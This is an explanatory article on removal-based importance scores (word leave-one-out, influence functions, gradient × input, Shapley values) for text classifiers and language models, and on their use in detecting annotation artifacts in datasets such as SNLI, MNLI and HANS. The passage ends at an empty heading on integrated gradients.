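# Leave-one-out and influence-function importance scores for text classifiers and their use in finding dataset artifacts

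## Text classifiers, word cues and two kinds of removal

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a classifier made a particular decision. One family of methods removes a word or a training example and uses the resulting change in the classifier's output as a score for what was removed. A word is deleted from the input, while a training example is removed from the training data and the classifier is trained again. Researchers use these scores, and approximations that need less computation, to explain single decisions and to look for dataset artifacts, which are cues in the training data that let a classifier get the right answer for a bad reason.

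### How a neural classifier reaches a label

The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. A network then combines the embeddings into a single vector $z$ that stands for the whole text. An LSTM, the older kind of network, works through the tokens in order and updates a running state at each step. BERT belongs to the transformers, in which the vector for each token draws on the vectors of all the others at once. Either way, a last layer computes one number per class, $r = Uz + c$, where $U$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ a vector of offsets. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

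$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{\exp(r_j)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and people usually call that probability the model's confidence.

Training sets the parameters, which are the embeddings, the weights inside the network, $U$ and $c$. For an example whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log \hat{p}_y$. It is zero if the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, about 0.69 at 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01. The gradient of the loss contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient and repeats this over many examples.

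BERT's developers first trained it on a huge amount of unlabelled text to predict masked words and whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting weights, adds a new last layer, and continues training on labelled examples of a specific task. This takes fairly little data. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used 10,000 examples and adjusted only the top four of BERT's twelve layers and the new last layer. Their sentiment classifier labelled 89.6% of held-out sentences correctly.

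### Two tasks and their data

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a good or a bad opinion. For example, "great movie, 6/10" counts as positive. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) published sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences. SST-2 is the version of their data with only two labels, positive and negative. The IMDB dataset, which Stanford distributes, contains whole film reviews with strong opinions, 25,000 each for training and testing.

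Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

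That example comes from the instructions to crowd workers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers received photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis per label, producing SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed much the same procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Both datasets remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on them and other NLI datasets.

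### What makes a cue an artifact

People who have to write three sentences per caption for hundreds of captions fall into habits, and those habits end up in the data. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define such dataset artifacts in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the text $x$ has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the training data come, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ the distribution of the task the model should learn. Then $f$ is a dataset artifact if $f(x)$ correlates with the label under $\mathcal{D}$ but not under $\mathcal{D}^*$. Nobody can sample from $\mathcal{D}^*$ directly. The closest substitute they imagine is to have a team of expert annotators label a careful random sample of the texts that the classifier will meet in practice.

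Whether a cue counts as an artifact therefore depends partly on what one takes the task to be. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the very strict view that if a task is supposed to test understanding of language, no single word should carry any information about the label on its own, and every such correlation is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It is associated with praise in real reviews, and someone who only wants to sort reviews would be right to use it. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" also appears in sarcasm and under negation, and would not decide on the word alone. So "amazing" is a legitimate cue if $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the reviews people really write, but an artifact if $\mathcal{D}^*$ is a test of reading. The choice matters less in NLI, where it is hard to see why the word "cat" should be evidence of a contradiction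 under any reading of the task.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call single tokens such as "cat" granular artifacts and patterns across words abstract artifacts. The best-known abstract artifact is lexical overlap, the share of a hypothesis's words that also occur in its premise, which isn't tied to any individual word.

A dataset can also contain an artifact that a given model doesn't use. Some IMDB reviews include a numerical rating, which reveals the label. To test whether their BERT classifier relied on these ratings, Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered them in 100 test reviews. Deleting the ratings flipped 9% of the predictions. Replacing each rating with 10 minus that rating flipped 34%, and writing 1 into positive reviews and 10 into negative ones flipped 38%. The classifier clearly used the ratings, though the apparent size of the effect varied fourfold with how they were altered. These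 figures are also averages, and even if a model generally relies on ratings, a particular prediction can still be based on something else.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a classifier with fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on genres that occur in the training data and 52.3% on the others, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural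 Language Inference*, tried an LSTM-based classifier on ten NLI datasets. It did better than always choosing the most frequent label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. Hypothesis-only baselines are still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which uses one built on ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer.

In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailed hypotheses, added details such as "tall" and "sad" with neutral ones, and "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradictions. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is probably in the last group because so many of the photos show dogs. "Animals" and "outdoors" both occur in the example from the workers' instructions, which may well have prompted workers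 to use them. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions.

However, some of a hypothesis-only classifier's correct predictions reflect facts about the world. In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses are about whether a participant in an event was sentient, aware and so on. The classifier scored 86.6% there, against 65.4% for always guessing the most frequent label, partly because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias, and it would be odd to remove it from the data as if it were an annotator's habit.

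Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that receive both sentences rely on the same cues. They split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but some of it would probably appear anyway, because examples that one classifier gets wrong are likely to be harder for other classifiers for many reasons. A correct answer on a single example also doesn't show whether a model relied on an artifact. In one SNLI example they give, the premise is about a man in a red cap and the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap." A model could answer "contradiction" by comparing the two sentences or from the word "nobody" alone.

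### HANS, a test for lexical overlap

Telling such models apart requires examples on which they must disagree. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a set of these for lexical overlap. They suspected that models had learned three shortcuts: that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, any contiguous stretch of itself, or any complete grammatical unit inside it. MNLI's training set favors the first shortcut, with 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate shortcut.

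McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, with 1,000 pairs per template. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They chose the vocabulary so that all the sentences were plausible, which stops a model from succeeding by rejecting absurd hypotheses. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each relevant construction.

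BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, was right on 84% of MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, it did as follows:

| Shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from the premise | 95% | 16% |
| Any contiguous stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT's accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain BERT's lopsided result.

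McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training set and retrained BERT, which then scored close to 100% in all six cells. The gain did not always carry over to sentence types missing from the added data. When they left out the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, compared with 100% after training on MNLI alone. It had probably learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. Even so, adding 8% more training data made the same architecture give nearly opposite answers, which is a good reason to look for the source of a prediction in the training examples as well as in the input.

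### What counting words can and cannot show

HANS required a guess about the artifact in advance. Counting methods need no such guess, at least for single words. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

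When all classes are equally common, this ranks words by $p(c \mid w)$ alone and ignores how often they occur. In Poliak and colleagues' counts, "opposing" appears five times, always in an entailment, so its raw PMI equals that of "Nobody" with its 52 contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with rare words by adding 100 to every count. Gardner and colleagues instead use a significance test. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences falls in one class, they compute

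$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected by chance, one third in SNLI. "Opposing" gets a $z$ of 3.2 and "Nobody" 10.2. After a strict correction for testing 28,000 different words, the threshold is about 5, so only "Nobody" counts as an artifact. The test also catches common words with a slight tilt. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in one class, has a $z$ of 5.7 and a PMI near zero. In SNLI the highest values for the neutral class belong to "for" and "to", which few people would have picked out by eye.

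Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator in a two-class task who discards, with probability $r$, any draft in which a given word appears with the "wrong" label. The expected fraction of sentences containing the word that have the favoured label is then $1/(2 - r)$, whatever the size of the dataset. With $r = 0.1$ this is 52.6%, a bias that is hard to notice in a few hundred sentences but easy to detect in a million.

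Neither PMI nor the $z$ test involves a model, so each gives the same list for every classifier trained on the data, even one that ignores all the listed words. Because they score each word separately, they also miss lexical overlap. To learn about a model, Gardner and colleagues queried ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. Each input was a single word, with the other sentence left empty. The model's average probability for a class was higher on the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that class than on the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

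### Two questions about one prediction

Han and colleagues discuss a HANS pair that their BERT classifier labeled correctly. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the classifier predicted entailment. The overlap shortcut also predicts entailment here, so the classifier could have relied on grammar or on shared words.

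Word leave-one-out tests which input words the entailment prediction depends on by deleting a word, such as "by" in the premise, and measuring how far the same model's probability of entailment falls. Leave-one-out retraining tests which training examples the prediction depends on by removing an MNLI pair, training a new model, and comparing the results. An influence function is a formula that estimates the effect of removing the pair without retraining. One of the training examples that Han and colleagues found to support this prediction most strongly was the sentence "Because you're having fun", paired with itself and labelled entailment. The pair has complete word overlap but no passive verb.

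## Scoring a word by deleting it

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "a great film" a probability of 0.90 of being positive, but gives "a film" only 0.60. Word leave-one-out gives "great" a score of 0.30, the difference between the two. In general, let $x$ be a text made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, let $y$ be a label, and let $f(y \mid x)$ be the classifier's output for that label. The score of word $i$ is

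$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x \setminus w_i)$$

where $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without that word. A positive score means that the word supports the label, and a negative score that it counts against it. If a word occurs twice, each occurrence gets its own score.

Computing the scores requires running the classifier on the full text and on each of the $n$ shortened texts, then taking the difference between the full-text output and each of the others. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 21 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). The method does not change the classifier or require access to its parameters, so it also works on a commercial model that returns only probabilities.

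### Choosing the deletion, the output and the label

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies removal-based explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model output they examine, and how they summarize the results. Word leave-one-out uses the simplest summary, the effect of removing one word at a time, but doesn't specify how to remove the word or which output to examine.

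One can delete a word by cutting it out so that its neighbors become adjacent, by replacing its embedding with zeros, or, in a transformer, by masking it so that its position remains but no other token can attend to it. All three can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and part of the score may then reflect the oddness of the input instead of the meaning of the word.

The output can be the probability $p$ of the label, its logarithm, or the logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose that deleting a certain word always lowers the logit by 2. The other two scores then depend on where the classifier started:

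| Logit | Probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 0.982 to 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| 0 to −2 | 0.500 to 0.119 | 0.381 | 1.434 |
| −4 to −6 | 0.018 to 0.002 | 0.016 | 1.984 |

Probabilities compress differences at both ends of the scale, while log-probabilities compress them only when the classifier is confident in the label. This compression doesn't change the order of the words within one text, because all three outputs rise and fall together. It does affect the result of averaging a word's scores over many texts or adding up the scores of several words.

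The score can be computed for the predicted label or the correct one. Scores for the predicted label explain the classifier's decision and can be computed for any text. Scores for the correct label show which words helped or hurt the classifier in reaching the right answer, which is useful for studying errors but requires labeled data. If the classifier outputs probabilities for two classes, the two scores are identical when the prediction is right and have opposite signs when it is wrong.

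### Erasing dimensions, hidden units and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea at three levels: single dimensions of an embedding, single units inside the network, and whole words. They used the correct label and measured the relative change in the loss, $S = -\log p$. The formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign from the scores in their tables. The tables fit the following version, in which $E$ is the set of examples where the word $w$ occurs:

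$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e \setminus w) - S(e)}{S(e)}$$

As with $g$, a positive score means that the word supports the label, here the correct one. A score of 1 means that deleting the word doubles the loss. The lowest possible score, −1, means that deleting the word reduces the loss to zero.

Li and colleagues started with embeddings. They trained small networks on eight tasks about words, such as tagging parts of speech, recognizing names, and predicting how often a word occurs in Wikipedia, and then set each of the 50 embedding dimensions to zero in turn. With GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. Both dimensions correlated with word frequency, with an $R^2$ of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26.

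With both dimensions removed and the networks retrained, importance spread over many of the other dimensions, and the networks mostly did as well as before. Part-of-speech accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.4% and name recognition from 95.4% to 95.9%. The clearest loss was in predicting word frequency itself, where the mean squared error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. So a large deletion score shows that the trained network depends on a feature, but not that the task requires it. A network trained without the feature may get much the same information from other features.

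In the part-of-speech tagger, the scores were lower and more even in the higher layers than in the input. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network spreads information from a few input dimensions over many hidden units, so losing any one unit affects the final decision less.

For words they used the sentiment treebank of Socher and colleagues with five labels, from very negative to very positive. They compared a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the running state keeps, and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. The three labeled 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of sentences correctly. Their scores for some typical sentiment words were:

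| Word | RNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| wonderful | 0.70 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| hated | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of their gates. That may be right, but dividing by the original loss exaggerates the difference. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and deleting "masterpiece" lowers this to 0.12, the relative score is about 104. If another model starts at 0.60 and falls to the same 0.12, the score is about 3.2. Some of the gap between the columns could therefore come from the better models starting out more confident.

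### Words that hurt the prediction

Some words had negative scores, so the model did better without them. The lowest score for the Bi-LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. Li and colleagues used such cases for error analysis and found four patterns:

- A sentiment word describes the film's content and not its quality, like "shame" in a sentence about what the characters feel (−0.84).
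- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" (−0.82).
- The word is ironic or describes something that isn't the case, as in "i should be enjoying this" (−0.81 for "enjoying").
- The sentence concedes a point before making the opposite one, as in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" (−0.72 for "pleasing").

In all four, the model seems to have treated a word as good or bad regardless of what surrounded it. Gardner and colleagues count such single-word cues as artifacts, and here they show up in individual predictions without anyone having to guess the words in advance. But the list contains only the most extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The scores also don't show where a bad association came from. For example, "dahmer", the name of a serial killer, has one of the low scores (−0.72) in a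 glowing sentence about an actor who played him, and one would have to look at the training data to find out why the name counted against a positive label.

### Searching for the fewest words that flip a decision

Deleting one word at a time reveals little about phrases, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the predicted label. Because a 120-word hotel review has about $10^{36}$ possible sets, too many to try, they trained a second network by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The network goes through the review and deletes or keeps each word. The reward is zero if the label stays the same and $1/|D|$ if it changes, so changing the label with two deletions earns 0.5 and with ten earns 0.1. A penalty for switching between deleting and keeping within a sentence encourages the network to delete or keep whole phrases.

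"Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure" looks for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes a classifier's prediction. It tests this on TripAdvisor reviews in which guests rated value, rooms, service and location separately, from 1 to 5. For each aspect, it uses the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the other ratings, because otherwise a model could predict the rating from the guest's general impression of the hotel. In the paper's examples, the deleted words mostly praise or criticize the aspect being predicted. Changing a Bi-LSTM's prediction took more deletions than changing that of a memory network, a model that can look back at individual words and sentences, and the words deleted for the Bi-LSTM sometimes included passages about other aspects.

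Li and colleagues read this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, but they show only a few examples and no counts. The Bi-LSTM was also a poor classifier, getting 29.8% of room ratings right, compared with 20% for guessing among the five ratings and 41.1% for a much simpler classifier based on word pairs. The search can also miss the smallest set of deletions, so when it flips a decision with five, fewer might have been enough.

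### Why single deletions miss redundant words

Consider a review that contains both "great" and "superb", and a classifier for which either word is enough. Let $a$ be 1 if "great" is present and 0 otherwise, let $b$ do the same for "superb", and let the logit of the positive class be

$$-2 + 6 \cdot \max(a, b)$$

With both words present, the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982. Deleting only "great" or only "superb" changes neither value, because the remaining word keeps the maximum at 1. Each word therefore scores exactly zero, whether the score uses probabilities or logits, though deleting both lowers the probability to 0.119. Someone reading only the scores would conclude that the classifier did not use these words, when its decision depends on them.

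A milder form of the problem does depend on whether the score uses the probability or the logit. If the logit is $-2 + 6a + 6b$, each word adds 6 to the logit whether or not the other is present. Deleting one word therefore gives a logit score of 6, but a probability score of only 0.018, because the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.982.

Deleting groups of words solves this if one can find the right groups. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, and a 120-word review has 7,140 pairs. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, take a more systematic approach and average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) writes the Shapley value of word $i$ as

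$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The weights are what one gets by adding the words in a random order and recording how much the output changes when word $i$ arrives. In the example, "great" comes first half the time and raises the probability by 0.863, and comes second half the time and changes nothing. Its value is 0.431, and so is that of "superb". Together they account for the whole 0.863, and this always holds: Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output with no words at all.

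They do lose something that single deletions show, however. Suppose that the classifier needs both words, so that the logit is $-2 + 6 \cdot \min(a, b)$:

| Classifier | Probability after deleting one word | Leave-one-out score of each word | Shapley value of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.982 | 0 | 0.431 |
| Both words are needed | 0.119 | 0.863 | 0.431 |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, so they do not distinguish a redundant word from an indispensable one. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for whole models. Two models with identical outputs each get a Shapley value of ½, although either could be removed without loss. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the rows, but in the second row they add up to 1.726, twice the total effect. Leave-one-out is preferable for predicting the effect of a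 particular deletion, and Shapley values for dividing up the credit for a decision.

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every one of the $2^n$ subsets of an input's $n$ words. Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) states that an accurate estimate can take up to thousands of forward passes per input and describes this as impractical for large models that process images and text. Many of the subsets also lack most of the words, so the inputs are even less natural than those with a single deletion.

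### Cheaper leave-one-out for large language models

Large language models often answer questions about long documents, and people want to know which sentences or passages an answer came from. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score a passage $s_i$ of a document $C$ by

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i)$$

where $Q$ is the question and $R$ the response that the model gave. This is the formula for $g$ again, with a passage in place of a word and the log-probability of a whole response in place of a label's. It takes one forward pass per passage plus one for the full document, which can cost far more than producing the response did.

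AttriBoT combines four ways of reducing computation. The first is to reuse stored results for the text before the deleted passage, which stay the same because each token in these models depends only on earlier tokens. This should halve the work, and in practice it made the computation 1.6 times as fast. The second is to delete whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered most. The third is to score the large model's response with a smaller model from the same family. The fourth is to use the smaller model to select sentences for the large model to score again.

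Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the large model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A shortlist of ten sentences from the 8-billion model contained 85% of the sentences with exceptionally high scores in the large model. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and the results still matched the exact scores better than earlier methods did.

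Scoring paragraphs first works only if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Repetition can make them differ, as in the "great" and "superb" example, where the individual scores would sum to zero but the pair would score 2.11. The high correlation therefore suggests that sentences within a HotpotQA paragraph seldom repeat each other. The sum could be less accurate for a prompt containing five news reports of the same event.

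Such repetition can lead to wrong conclusions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT's scores to separate what a model took from its prompt from what it learned in training. If no passage has a positive score, the paper's rule attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge. But a prompt that states the answer twice could also leave every passage without a positive score, even if the answer never appeared in training.

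AttriBoT has no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, under an assumption about the model. They replace deletion with a weight for each token that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (absent), and expand the output as a Taylor series in these weights around the full prompt. One backward pass, which computes gradients, gives the exact first-order terms for all tokens. These terms are closely related to gradient × input, a score computed from a word's embedding and its gradient. There are too many higher-order terms to compute, so the algorithm estimates them from derivatives in random directions.

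If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, then with 99% probability every estimate has an error at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of evaluations needed is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the prompt's length, so halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

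Their experiment, which they acknowledge is tiny, used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and one prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured. But they scored the passage with the answer exactly and used the algorithm only for the other eleven. For a prompt this short, 12 ordinary deletions might also have been faster. It is still unknown whether the condition holds for large models and long prompts.

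Other methods try to predict the effects of deletions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others. A transformer has many sets of these weights, called heads, and averaging over all of them works for some models and fails for others. Their method instead learns how much to rely on each head from 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores were about as good as those from fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for every text.

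The training deletions in their method remove each token with a probability of one half, so the scores reflect average effects over many partly deleted texts rather than leave-one-out effects. Like Shapley values, these scores can give redundant text some credit. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, also score subsets, but choose each new subset based on the results so far. They needed up to 30% fewer model runs than existing methods for equal or better quality.

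Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, bring these ideas back to classification. They use language models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers without writing any text. They computed leave-one-out scores for the predicted answer on 44,747 training questions and fitted a linear function that predicts the scores from attention weights. The function adds 2–7% to the time a decision takes, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long.

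A method succeeded on a question if its highest-scoring passage was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The test covered 3,279 questions from seven datasets. For one of the larger models, Jevidence succeeded on 90.3% of them and leave-one-out on 78.4%. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to as many as 128 random deletions per question, reached 86.4%. Kernel SHAP reached 62.6% with 32 samples, fewer than the 36 passage scores it had to estimate for a typical document.

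Although Jevidence was trained to imitate leave-one-out, it beat it by 12 points. Cheng and colleagues explain this by sorting the questions by the effect of deleting passages. Where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, Jevidence was ahead by only 1.2 points for one model and 4.6 for another. It was ahead by 20 to 42 points on the remaining questions, where only deleting all the marked passages together had an effect, where unmarked passages contained the same evidence, or where the model did not need the document at all.

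The first two cases involve redundancy in real documents, where leave-one-out misses evidence that the model may well have used. In the third, the model can answer without the document, so a score near zero for every passage accurately describes what the model depends on. This counts as a failure in the test only because Cheng and colleagues are looking for passages that justify the answer, whether or not the model used them.

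## Gradients as a shortcut for word deletion

Scoring each word of a 20-word sentence by deletion takes 21 forward passes, including one for the full sentence. Anyone with access to the classifier's internals can estimate all 20 scores with one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, as in training, but it continues down to the embeddings of the input words and leaves the parameters unchanged.

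### Estimating a deletion from a slope

The classifier's output $f$ for a label is a function of the word embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} f$ contains the rate at which the output changes as each number in the embedding of word $i$ increases. If the embedding changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats $f$ as linear near the current input.

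One way to delete a word is to set its embedding to zero, which means choosing $\delta = -e_i$. The drop in the output is then

$$f(e) - f(e \text{ with } e_i = 0) \approx e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

The left side is the word's leave-one-out score, and the right side is gradient × input. If a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.1, −0.05), its gradient × input score is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so deleting it should lower the output by about 0.15. As with leave-one-out, a negative score means the word counts against the label.

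The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and shrinking a whole embedding to zero may not be small. It also estimates the effect of zeroing a word's embedding rather than deleting the word. Liaw and colleagues instead use a first-order approximation of the effect of gradually reducing the attention from other tokens to a given token.

Some researchers use only the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} f \rVert$, often called "saliency". It has no sign, so it does not distinguish words that support a label from words that oppose it. It also ignores the embedding. For a word with the embedding (2, 0) and the gradient (0, 3), the gradient's length is 3 but gradient × input is 0. Replacing this word could change the output a lot, while shrinking its embedding to zero should change the output little.

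Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments, \$100,000 that returns 1.05 times its value and \$1,000 that returns ten times its value. The second has the larger gradient, so the next dollar should go there. But the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final capital and the second for \$10,000.

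### Saturation and the choice of output

Suppose that the logit of the positive class is $-2 + 3a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ again mark the presence of "great" and "superb". With both words, the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982. The scores of each word depend on the output:

| Output | Gradient × input | Drop after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probability | 0.054 | 0.295 |
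| Probability | 0.053 | 0.251 |

The logit is a linear function of the two words, so the gradient approximation is exact for the logit. The probability is a nonlinear function of the logit. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.018 when $p$ is 0.982, at a logit of 4. Deleting a word moves the logit from 4 to 1, where the curve is much steeper, but the gradient reflects only the slope at 4. The flattening of the curve as $p$ approaches 0 or 1 is called saturation, and here it makes the estimated drop in probability almost five times too small.

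Gradient × input can also overestimate the effect of deleting a word. If the logit is 0 and a word contributes 3 to it, gradient × input on the probability is 0.75, but deleting the word lowers the probability by only 0.453. The probability starts at 0.5, so it could not have fallen by more than that.

As with leave-one-out, computing gradient × input from the probability instead of the logit ranks the words within a text the same way but distorts comparisons between texts, so the logit is usually the safer choice.

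Any comparison of gradients with deletions should use the same output for both. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) defines deletion by the drop in a probability, but gradient × input by the gradient of a "class score". If this score is a logit, some of the disagreement between the methods could come from the difference in outputs.

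Using the logit does not help if the flattening happens earlier in the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a common network component, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by 1.

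### Integrated gradients

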